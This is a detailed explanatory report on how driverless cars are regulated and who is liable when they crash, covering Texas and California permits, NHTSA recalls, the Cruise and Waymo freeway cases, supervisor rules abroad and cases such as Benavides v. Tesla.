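Under a 2017 Texas law, a company could run a car with nobody aboard if the car was insured, registered, able to obey traffic law and fitted with a crash recorder. The company needed no state permit, and cities could not add their own rules. Aurora sent out its first driverless truck in Texas in April 2025, and Tesla first removed its safety monitors there. Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry a safety driver. State rules are probably part of the reason, since only Waymo had a permit for driverless deployment in California in June 2026.

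Texas has since moved some way towards California's model. Senate Bill 2807, a 2025 law, requires commercial operators to get authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department before they run vehicles without a driver. The requirement took effect in 2026. The company must state that its vehicles meet the legal conditions and can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, and it must give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the vehicles. Texas sets no minimum mileage, but it can suspend or restrict an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

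The federal government does not approve driving software before its release. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and if they later find a safety defect they must file a recall with NHTSA, even if they have already repaired every car. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes an example from May 2025. Waymo's cars had hit chains, gates and similar barriers at low speed at least seven times between 2022 and 2024. NHTSA asked about the crashes in May 2024, and Waymo had updated all 1,212 cars by late December, more than four months before the recall.

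A company can also file a recall before it has a remedy, as Waymo did after the flood in San Antonio. NHTSA then told the company to describe the remedy in an amended report. Until then, its cars ran under limits that Waymo had devised itself.

Recalls are useful even when nobody has to take a car to a garage, because they give the public a dated account of what went wrong. Much of what outsiders know about Waymo's faults comes from recall filings. But the company usually decides when it has fixed the problem and when its cars can return to the roads where it happened. NHTSA can investigate afterwards whether a recall worked, as it is doing for the school-bus software.

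### Cruise

Before Cruise, the DMV had taken action against only one developer, Pony.ai. In October 2021 one of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign. NHTSA traced the crash to tiny rounding errors, which could cause the software to register the car as being in the wrong place. The system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV withdrew Pony.ai's permit and restored it in 2022 on the condition that a safety driver be aboard.

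Cruise was a much larger operation. In August 2023 the utilities commission let it sell rides in San Francisco at all hours. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit, so it negotiated, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a normal way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here staying put would have been far safer.

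The DMV accused Cruise of showing its officials a video only up to the first stop. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and that employees who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million because its written crash reports also left out the dragging.

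On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but left in place its permit to test with a driver. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operation across the country, and when it resumed testing in other states in 2024 it put people back behind the wheel. General Motors, its main owner, stopped funding the robotaxi programme late that year and confirmed in February 2025 that the service would not return. California State Assembly notes that GM still uses Cruise's technology to improve Super Cruise, a driver assistance system that requires drivers to watch the road.

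A human driver started the collision, and Cruise could correct the software that moved the car afterwards. If Cruise had given a full account early, it might have faced only a recall and a pause of some months, though its record that August would have counted against it. The DMV had based its approval partly on Cruise's own evidence. Once officials thought the company had misled them about a crash, they had little reason to trust anything else it had submitted.

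### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

The 2026 rules gave the DMV milder powers. It can now reduce a company's fleet or hours, restrict the kinds of road it uses, or require a test driver to be aboard again. In November it used these powers to take Waymo off the freeways, after Waymo tried three times in seven months to keep its cars out of closed lanes.

| What happened | What Waymo or the regulator did | What followed |
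|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix: cars drive past ramp-closure signs in six incidents | Waymo limits freeway driving until it has improved how cars respond to closures | More incursions within a month |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area: seven cars drive between cones into lanes with active roadworks | Waymo pauses freeway service, recalls 3,871 cars and updates their software | Eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November |
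| 5 and 6 November, Bay Area: three cars enter roadworks; another tries to pass a police traffic break | Waymo narrows its operational design domain to avoid closures | Three more cars enter closed lanes on 9 November |
| 9 November: the three further incursions | California bans Waymo from its freeways on 11 November; Waymo halts freeway service everywhere and recalls 4,488 cars | No final remedy by the end of November |

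In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that in the spring incidents its software either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second fault might explain why a car would speed up where a person would slow down. Elliot Slade, who was riding home to San Francisco with his fiancée that May, wrote that his car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police, according to SFist (2026). He told reporters he had thought they were going to die. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo gave him three free rides, each worth up to $40.

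Waymo's internal Safety Board decided on the recall on 8 June. Waymo began installing the software update on 16 June, filed the recall the next day and finished the installation on 29 June. At the time of filing, NHTSA's record contained only a general promise of better software and procedures. The update was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, prioritise them over other freeway hazards and slow the car if it might already be in one. Waymo also enabled its remote assistants to do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone, so it was relying more on people even before the trouble in the autumn.

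Waymo told NHTSA that its cars began to return to the freeways on 25 June. Most press accounts put the return in July, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported it only on the 29th. Perhaps Waymo started with a few cars or without paying passengers. The amended filing that describes the remedy is dated 2 July, a week after the cars began to return. Under the recall system, Waymo didn't need NHTSA to agree that the remedy worked before returning to the freeways.

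It is unclear from the new incursions whether the June update was useless or only incomplete. Waymo had by then extended freeway service to Austin and enlarged its Californian service area, so its cars may have been passing many more closures. But the change of 6 November clearly fell short. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) explains that Waymo altered its operational design domain that day to keep cars away from freeway closures, and three days later three of its cars drove through lanes coned off for roadworks.

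Waymo says that none of the 11 incidents that autumn caused a collision or an injury, though people on foot were working in some of the closures. Eleven incidents are too few to be strong evidence that the risk was low. If each incursion had a 20 per cent chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance that none of the 11 did.

California's order took effect on 11 November, but the DMV made it public only on the 17th. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department decided Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active work zones. The DMV imposed the order by adding a restriction to Waymo's deployment permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where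 the order did not apply.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One was for cars that responded badly to police directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished installing the fix on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other, number 26E086, was for freeway driving and had no such fix, so the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), dated 30 November, reports that the freeway recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet, with both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. The June recall had covered only the fifth.

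Supervision has therefore come back. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, a year after it had opened freeway rides to the public without them. It is less clear where Waymo can run these tests. Engadget understood that they might take place outside California. In The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, a DMV spokesman describes a ban on operating and testing "driverless vehicles", which might still allow tests with a specialist aboard.

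California had licensed Waymo, but its cars still drove into roadworks there in May, and the DMV evidently let them return that summer, so the case doesn't show that permits keep unready cars off the road. The permit did let the DMV restrict Waymo within a week of the incidents it cited, and keep the restriction until Waymo proves that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. In June, Waymo had decided for itself that they could. The DMV's milder powers also helped. In 2023 it might have had to choose between suspending the whole service and asking for a voluntary cut. This time Waymo could keep providing more than half a million trips a week on other streets.

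### Countries that require a supervisor

Texas and California mostly let the company decide how many people support a driverless car. Germany, Japan and China write a human role into their rules, although the person's duties differ a good deal between the three countries.

| Country | Who the rules require | Main duties | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A Technical Supervisor | Approve manoeuvres that the car proposes; switch the system off if necessary; contact passengers after a stop | No fixed limit |
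| Japan | A "specified automated operation supervisor", aboard or at a remote site | Monitor the service and respond to crashes and breakdowns | No fixed limit |
| China (national guidance for taxis) | A safety officer aboard, or a remote one if the taxi is fully driverless | Monitor the taxi and step in when needed | Up to three |

Germany created its Technical Supervisor role in 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act to allow cars without drivers in approved areas. If a car can go no further without breaking a traffic rule, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, suggest a way to continue, and send the Supervisor enough data to judge the suggestion. If a lorry unloading in a narrow street blocked the way, the car might propose crossing the centre line, and the Supervisor would decide whether it may. Even with approval, the car must not make any manoeuvre that would endanger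 someone. A separate ordinance requires the Supervisor to have technical training.

This is close to what May Mobility's assistants do when they approve a choice outside the car's usual driving behaviour. The main difference is that German law makes an identifiable person answerable for the decision, whereas an American company can change or abolish the job whenever it likes. The German rule would not necessarily have prevented the remote assistant's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, because a Technical Supervisor could have misread the same video.

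Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023. An operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint supervisors. A remote supervisor needs equipment that shows the vehicle's surroundings and must stop the service if that equipment fails. The first permit went to a service in the small town of Eiheiji, whose carts travel at about walking pace or a little faster on a former railway line. A supervisor with a video link can do far more to protect people there than on a freeway.

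China's transport ministry issued national guidance on a trial basis in December 2023. Under this guidance, self-driving buses, taxis and lorries should generally have a driver or safety officer aboard. The exception is fully driverless taxis, which may use remote safety officers in designated areas if the city government consents, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. Cities such as Shenzhen and Beijing also have their own regulations.

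At that ratio, Waymo would need about 530 people on duty instead of 70 for the roughly 1,590 cars it has moving at an average moment. At the $30 an hour assumed earlier, they would cost about $6.70 a ride, compared with 88 cents. That is still only a third of the cost of putting a driver in each car, so the rule wouldn't make driverless taxis pointless, but it would remove much of the benefit of software that rarely needs help.

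A fixed ratio of people to cars is easy to check, and it would have given Waymo far more people during the power cut. But it doesn't account for how often the cars need help. A company with poor software might need one person for every two cars, while a company with good software might need only one for every hundred on an ordinary day. A limit on how long a stopped car may wait for an answer would address the problem more directly, and California's 30-second rule for emergency calls is a small step toward such a limit.

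### One national rule or many local ones?

American companies want Congress to replace the differing state rules with national ones. Their best example is Aurora's truck route from Texas to Phoenix, which crosses New Mexico, so one trip falls under three states' laws. A truck that met Arizona's rules but not New Mexico's would need a human driver for the middle of the journey. Companies also argue that the software is the same everywhere, and that one federal agency could judge a safety case better than 50 state departments that mainly handle licences and number plates.

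Congress has been trying to write such a law since 2017, when the House passed a bill that died in the Senate. In February 2026 a House subcommittee approved a new version, the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require companies to have a safety case and would stop states from regulating how automated vehicles perform. It would also let a manufacturer put up to 90,000 cars without standard controls on the road each year under an exemption, up from 2,500. California's order that November shows that states could still restrict a driverless service they thought dangerous. NHTSA has separately been revising vehicle standards that assume a human driver, such as those for pedals and mirrors.

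In January 2026 a United Nations working party agreed a draft regulation on automated driving systems that would reach much further. It sent the draft to the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote on it in June. The draft would require a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, physical tests and continued reporting once the vehicles are in use. Countries in the UN's system of mutual recognition accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer would not have to repeat the whole process in each. The United States is outside that system because its manufacturers certify their own vehicles. National traffic law, such as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, would still determine whether a car may drive with nobody in charge aboard, even in a country that applies the regulation.

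Critics of a single national rule point out that local people usually see problems first. Austin's school district and San Francisco's dispatchers both did, but they had little power to fix them. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the utilities commission to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially citywide, citing 911 calls about stalled cars. The commission later let both Waymo and Cruise expand, and within days Cruise had trouble with emergency crews.

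Some critics think even California is too permissive. The Teamsters, a union that represents lorry drivers, sued in August 2026 to overturn the new truck rules, arguing that the DMV had adopted them by a flawed process. One of the union's California leaders warned that Waymo's dangers "scale up exponentially" with trucks up to 16 times heavier (Teamsters, 2026). The union also has jobs to protect, and the record of Waymo's cars in cities is weak evidence about another company's trucks. Still, a truck that entered a closed lane at freeway speed could do far more damage than a car. If that happened once in a million miles, for example, California's 500,000 supervised miles would be too few to show how often it happens.

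National and local powers can coexist. In Germany, a federal authority approves the vehicle and a state authority approves the area where it will drive. Japan also separates approval of the vehicle from permission to run a service, and its prefectures consult the local mayor about passenger services. An American law could similarly require one federal review of the software and let states restrict it on particular roads. If federal law had denied states that power, the November restriction might have depended on a recall in which Waymo chose its own date to return.

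Cities need some power too, though for most of this they need less than states. California now lets local emergency officials send companies an electronic order to clear an area, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. A fire chief can issue that order without evaluating lidar or safety cases, or waiting for state or federal regulators to decide whether the cars are safe.

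## Who is liable when a self-driving car crashes?

After an ordinary crash, the driver and the owner may usually be liable, but the manufacturer very rarely is, according to Guild Yule's *Insurance and Liability Implications of the transition to Self Driving Vehicles* (2019). As software takes over the driving, the company behind it bears more of the cost. How much more depends largely on whether the person supervising the car was a customer or an employee.

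### Negligence, defects and strict liability

Negligence is carelessness that causes harm, such as when a driver hits a cyclist while reading a text message. The injured person has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and so caused the injury. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) takes the reasonable-person standard from an English case of 1856.

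A product liability claim is about the car rather than the driver. The injured person argues that the car's design was defective or that the maker gave inadequate warnings. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) sets out the two tests Florida courts use for a defect. Under the first, a car is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and the car is not reasonably safe without it.

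Strict liability means the injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Product liability is often strict, but the claimant still has to prove a defect, and arguing about a "reasonable" alternative design comes close to arguing about whether the engineers took enough care. Florida also judges a product by the technology that existed when the company made it. Skadden's *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019) adds that in many states a maker that took reasonable care and built a state-of-the-art product is generally not liable.

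A claim that software was defective also usually costs more to prove than a claim that a driver was careless. A witness and a few photographs may be enough to prove carelessness, but a claimant usually needs engineers to prove a defect, and the engineers need records that the maker holds.

### One crash, four supervisors

Suppose a car stops at a crosswalk next to a parked van, then pulls away and hits a woman who is still crossing. A careful driver would have seen her. Her medical bills, lost wages and other losses come to $1 million. The law varies between American states, but the results would typically look like this:

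| Supervisor | What went wrong | What she has to show | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 driver | The software pulled away and the driver let it | The driver was careless; to claim from the maker, a defect or poor warnings | The driver's insurer, plus the maker for any share a jury gives it |
| Safety driver | The software pulled away and the employee didn't brake | The employee was careless, or the car was defective | The company |
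| Remote assistant | The assistant told the car that the crosswalk was clear | The assistant was careless, or the system was badly designed | The company, perhaps with a contractor |
| Nobody | The software pulled away | The car was defective, or the company was careless in testing or running it | The company |

In the Level 2 case, a jury might put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver and 33 per cent on the maker. The driver would owe $670,000 and the maker $330,000. If state law made each pay only their own share, and the driver had only $100,000 of insurance and no savings, the woman would receive $430,000. The division of fault therefore matters to her as well as to the maker.

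When the car has a safety driver, it matters much less to the victim whether the jury blames the software or the person, because an employer generally has to pay for its employees' carelessness at work. The company owes the full $1 million either way. The same rule covers a remote assistant whom the company employs. If the assistant works for a contractor, the two firms may argue over who pays, but the company's software still acted on the assistant's answer.

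When no human was supervising the car, the company is the obvious one to pay, but the victim's claim may be harder to prove because nobody was careless at the moment of the crash. A lawyer will hire experts for a $1 million claim, but not for a $15,000 injury that needs $200,000 of expert work. Removing the supervisor therefore moves the loss to the company only if victims can afford to bring a claim.

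A company that removes its own safety drivers was already paying for all of its crashes, so its share of each loss doesn't change. But a company that stops requiring its customers to supervise goes from paying perhaps 33 per cent of each loss to paying all of it. If its cars crash at rate c with a supervisor and it pays a share s of the losses, its crash costs per mile stay the same only if the crash rate falls to s × c. At a share of 33 per cent, it would need about two-thirds fewer crashes to break even.

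### Benavides v. Tesla

The 33 per cent figure comes from a real case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance, in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. His Model S went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and injured him.

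In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensation at $129 million and found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Tesla's share was $42.57 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict.

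The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three features it lacked: a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber, which supports Tesla, replies that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no 2019 car would have saved him from his own recklessness. It says that the three features were neither customary nor widely available, and that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for hazards that aren't there and cause a rear-end collision.

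The point about braking is reasonable, but the other two features did exist. General Motors had sold Super Cruise, with a camera facing the driver and a map of permitted freeways, since 2017. In a car with that system, McGee would have had to steer at a junction in the Keys. He might still have reached for the phone, but he could hardly have thought that the car was watching the road. That belief is central to the plaintiffs' case. As Curley (2026) summarizes the argument in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, they told the appeal court that the jury had heard enough to conclude that the driver "was misled about the safety" of Autopilot.

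Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, was still undecided in November 2026, when the company again urged the judges to throw out the $243 million verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

| Possible decision | Tesla would owe |
|---|---|
| Uphold everything | $242.6 million |
| Limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation | $170.3 million |
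| Limit them to the same amount as that share | $85.1 million |
| Remove them | $42.6 million |
| Enter judgment for Tesla | Nothing |

Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. The trial judge based the cap on the full $129 million in compensation, which allows up to $387 million in punitive damages, while the Chamber wants to base it only on Tesla's share. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asks the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court does neither, they ask it to cut the punitive award to three times the compensation.

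The punitive damages seem more likely to be overturned than the finding of liability. In *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, a Florida appeal court refused in 2025 to allow punitive damages because the system met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misusing it. Federal judges applying Florida law must follow such rulings unless they have good reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree.

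The Benavides verdict also differed from earlier ones, since Californian juries had cleared Tesla in two Autopilot trials in 2023. In September 2025, the month after the Miami verdict, Tesla settled two more suits over fatal crashes in California on confidential terms. Electrek counted dozens of similar cases still in the courts in February 2026.

### Who takes the blame?

McGee admitted looking for his phone, and the jury put most of the fault on him. Some researchers think people in his position take too much of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

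Elish's main examples come from outside road transport. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had inferred it from the level in another tank, which misled them. Operators don't always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the technicians had no way to tell that it had malfunctioned, and the blame went to its software and manufacturer.

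Self-driving cars fit the idea in some ways. Within days of the crash in Tempe, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault, before investigators had described what was wrong with its software. Prosecutors later charged only the safety driver. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) says Uber was not charged because the evidence needed for a criminal case was lacking. In *Preventing a collision with the future*, Hindin (2022) describes a 2019 crash in Gardena, California, in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light at 74 mph and killed two people in a Honda Civic. The Tesla's driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and got probation, and nobody charged Tesla.

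Compensation has followed a different pattern from criminal charges, because victims tend to sue whoever can pay, while prosecutors look for a person whose conduct fits an existing crime. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family less than two weeks after she died. In Benavides, Tesla was ordered to pay nearly six times its share of the compensation. Cruise, which had nobody in the car to blame, reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the woman its car dragged, although a human driver had hit her first. Elish limits her argument to how the public sees blame and doesn't try to explain legal liability.

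A person can also deserve some of the blame. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and the safety driver in Tempe had a brake pedal and a clear duty to watch. Both had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were acting on false information. But if people reliably stop watching a car that drives well, the maker can foresee it. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), by researchers who study how people work with automation, argues that these crashes were predictable from experience in aviation, and that courts should use research in their field to decide what a maker could have foreseen. On that view, the driver's failure to watch is a poor defence for the company, even though the driver can fairly be criticised for it.

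### Britain's protection for the person in the seat

British law will deal with this by stating when the person is no longer the driver. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, ready to step in immediately. A Level 2 car can't qualify, so its driver stays responsible.

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which would normally be its manufacturer or software developer. That company has general responsibility for keeping the car up to the standard. If the car doesn't need anyone aboard who could take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the trip, with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Waymo's remote staff do much the same job, but in Britain a company would need a licence for it.

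A person who sits where they could take control while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge". If the car runs a red light while they are reading, they have not committed an offence. This protection ends if the car has asked them to take over and the time allowed has run out. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, a car they leave parked illegally, or a system they have tampered with so that it runs where it shouldn't.

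Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also covers a late handover. Suppose the car speeds towards a junction and the person takes over too late to stop. They are not guilty of an offence that results from what the car did if they then drove as well as anyone could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver. This rule comes closer to a legal ban on moral crumple zones than anything in American law. The Act doesn't specify how many seconds the handover must allow, but the government must require enough time for the person to prepare and take control, and the car must cope safely if they never do.

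The government can restrict, suspend or withdraw the company's authorisation, and a single traffic infraction is enough grounds, but the company doesn't stand trial as if it were a careless driver. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer must pay the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The woman at the crosswalk would therefore not need to prove that the software was defective before she was paid.

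Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force, and the government aims to implement it in 2027, according to the *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) lists the progress up to July. Permits for driverless taxis and buses became available on 15 May 2026, and applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later. The government consulted until September on safety principles meant to make self-driving cars at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. From 7 January 2027, companies may not advertise a car to British buyers as "self-driving", "autonomous" or "driverless" unless the government has recognised it as able to drive itself. This would address a complaint in Benavides that the marketing encouraged drivers to trust the car too much.

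### Europe's new rules on proof

The European Union has focused on making defects easier to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including cloud software, as a product and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

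Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) describes the main changes. A court can order the company to hand over evidence. If the company doesn't, the court can presume that the product was defective unless the company shows otherwise. A maker also can't escape liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if a software update or the lack of a safety update caused it. This matters for cars whose software changes every few weeks, such as the Waymo cars that began passing school buses after a new release.

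The right to evidence may matter most to the woman at the crosswalk. The car's logs would show whether its software detected her and whether a remote assistant told it to go. Chambers' *Defective by design* explains that she must present enough facts to make her claim plausible before a court will order disclosure. The fact that she was hit on a crosswalk would help her do that.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, but the directive leaves open what that means for a self-driving car. People could reasonably expect either a car that is safer than human drivers on average or one that never hits a pedestrian in plain view. A company with Waymo's record would argue for the first and the victim for the second, and judges in different countries may disagree.

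The new rules may also take effect unevenly. EU countries have to put the directive into their own law, and by June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Cars already on the market stay under the old rules, though a substantial update could bring a car under the new ones. Britain is considering a similar change. Its Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software as a product, with a final report due in late 2027.

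### Should software have to drive like a careful person?

In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". If the software drove in a way that would be negligent for a human, the manufacturer would be liable for negligence. The woman at the crosswalk would only have to show that a careful driver would not have pulled away. This would avoid most arguments about defects. Nobody would need to find the faulty line of code or propose a better design, so even a $15,000 claim could be worth bringing. If she had run out against a red light, the company could still argue that she was partly to blame.

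Koopman (2023) explains in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* that the standard is a reasonable driver rather than an average one. For cars that share the driving with a person, *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, by Widen and Koopman, proposes rules for when responsibility passes between them. A person who takes over would have a grace period in which they could not be blamed for a crash. A person supervising the car would have to step in when they should reasonably know to, but the manufacturer would have to monitor their attention effectively.

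*Mind the Gaps* raises the objection that software can't be careless, because carelessness is a state of mind, though it also accepts that people expect a machine to be as safe as the person it replaces. The objection isn't very damaging, since Widen and Koopman openly call the computer driver a legal fiction, and the law has long treated companies as persons.

It is harder to say what a careful driver would do. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, note that people have argued about good driving for over a century and still have no shared framework for it. A car with lidar may also be able to detect someone no human could see, and a human standard would excuse the car for hitting that person. The claimant could presumably still bring a product liability claim. Koopman would keep such claims in their usual role, and objects only to making them the sole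 remedy for everyday crashes.

Companies may also object that the proposal would punish a fleet that prevents far more injuries than it causes. Koopman and Widen reply that a good average doesn't excuse negligent driving in a particular case. A human driver who negligently hits a cyclist still has to pay, even after 30 years without a crash. Courts have made this rule stricter over time. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* cites a 1984 finding by an Australian law commission that the need to prove fault had lost much of its meaning in motor cases. A computer driver might therefore face something close to strict liability in practice.

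The proposal does not address dangerous driving that injures nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus, because no one has a claim to make. The police or a regulator still has to deal with those cases.

### Makers who accept liability

A few carmakers have promised to pay for crashes without waiting for a new law. Volvo said in 2015 that it would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself, though it had no such car on sale. Mercedes-Benz took a similar position on Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. These promises are valuable to drivers who have been told they can look away. Mercedes's promise was also fairly cheap to make, because Drive Pilot worked only on certain freeways and the promise would not cover a crash caused by a driver who ignored a request to take over.

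Tesla has made no such general promise for its Level 2 software. The usual defence, that the driver should have taken over, will be much harder to use for the Cybercabs it has begun to sell to private buyers, because the cars have no controls for a driver. An owner might still be at fault for ignoring a broken sensor or a worn tyre.

Insurers have a financial interest in getting the risk right. Swiss Re's study found far fewer claims against Waymo than against human drivers. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half its usual rate per mile while "Full Self-Driving" was on. This is evidence that Lemonade expects those miles to cost it less, but a human supervises them, so the rate doesn't show what an insurer would charge without the supervisor.

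### Does liability delay the driver's removal?

Fear of liability could keep human supervisors in cars longer than safety requires. *Self driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* (2015) predicted that makers might hesitate to sell fully self-driving cars because they would face more of the claims. The Chamber argues similarly, calling the Benavides verdict an "innovation tax". An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that such verdicts encourage companies to build safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups represent people with money at stake, and the Chamber's brief doesn't name any product that a company has withdrawn or delayed because of the verdict. Tesla began public rides without a monitor in the car five months after it lost the case.

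For a large robotaxi fleet, ordinary claims are probably too small to matter much. Waymo's cars are in about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Assuming each crash cost the company $100,000, the bill would be about 7 cents a mile. By comparison, a driver paid $30 an hour in a car averaging 15 mph costs $2 a mile. Even a $243 million verdict every year would add only about $1.17 a mile for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week.

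The same verdict would ruin a company with a small fleet. It would come to about $550 for each of the 440,000 driverless miles that Aurora had logged by July 2026. Fear of liability should therefore affect a company most just before it removes its first drivers, when it has little revenue and little evidence about how its vehicles perform alone. This is hard to confirm from outside, because a company that waits for legal reasons can say it is waiting for safety reasons. The best example is Google, which abandoned its freeway system after the 2012 trial. Liability was reportedly one of several worries behind that decision.

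When the human supervisor is liable, the maker can sell software that still makes serious mistakes. According to *Unsafe At Any Level*, Tesla and Uber's standard response to the first six deaths was that the driver knew the system was imperfect and should have been paying attention. Most new cars in China have Level 2 systems, while Level 3 is still rare. This is consistent with makers preferring to leave the risk with their customers, but Level 2 is also much easier to build, so we can't tell from this how much of the difference is due to liability.

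The Benavides verdict made that arrangement more expensive, mainly through punitive damages. If the Eleventh Circuit removes them and keeps the division of fault, Tesla will owe only a third of the compensatory damages the jury set. A maker that took over supervision from the customer would owe the full amount, so if it expected the same split in future cases, it would need to cut its crashes by about two-thirds to avoid paying more than it would by leaving supervision to the customer.

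## What has slowed deployment most, and was the caution worth it?

There are five common explanations for the slow spread of driverless cars: companies feared lawsuits, the technology wasn't ready, companies couldn't prove it was ready, regulators held it back, and it cost too much. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) counts about 8,000 robotaxis in some 20 cities at the end of 2025, 16 years after Google's first road tests. The white paper *Autonomous Vehicles* attributes the slow spread to a combination of technology, regulation and economics. All five explanations are probably partly right, but they lead to different predictions.

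| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Immature technology | No place has a large fleet until the software works, however loose its rules |
| Burden of proof | Fleets start tiny even where no permit is needed, and their early record turns out to be good |
| Regulation | Permissive places get large fleets first, and a car that works elsewhere stops at the border |
| Liability | Companies hold back even where they have permission, especially small companies |
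| Cost | Companies with cheap cars grow fastest, and start where taxi drivers earn the most |

### Arizona, Texas and California

If permits had been the main obstacle, Arizona and Texas should have had large driverless fleets years before California. Waymo did open to the general public around Phoenix years before San Francisco, but that service stayed very small. Waymo did not pass one million driverless miles across all its cities until January 2023 (Waymo, 2023), a distance its fleet now covers in less than two days.

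The Verge Today and evmagz report Waymo's rider-only miles by city for June 2024 and June 2025, and Waymo has published totals for December 2025 and June 2026.

| Total by | Phoenix | California | Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 15.4 million | 6.8 million | 14,000 |
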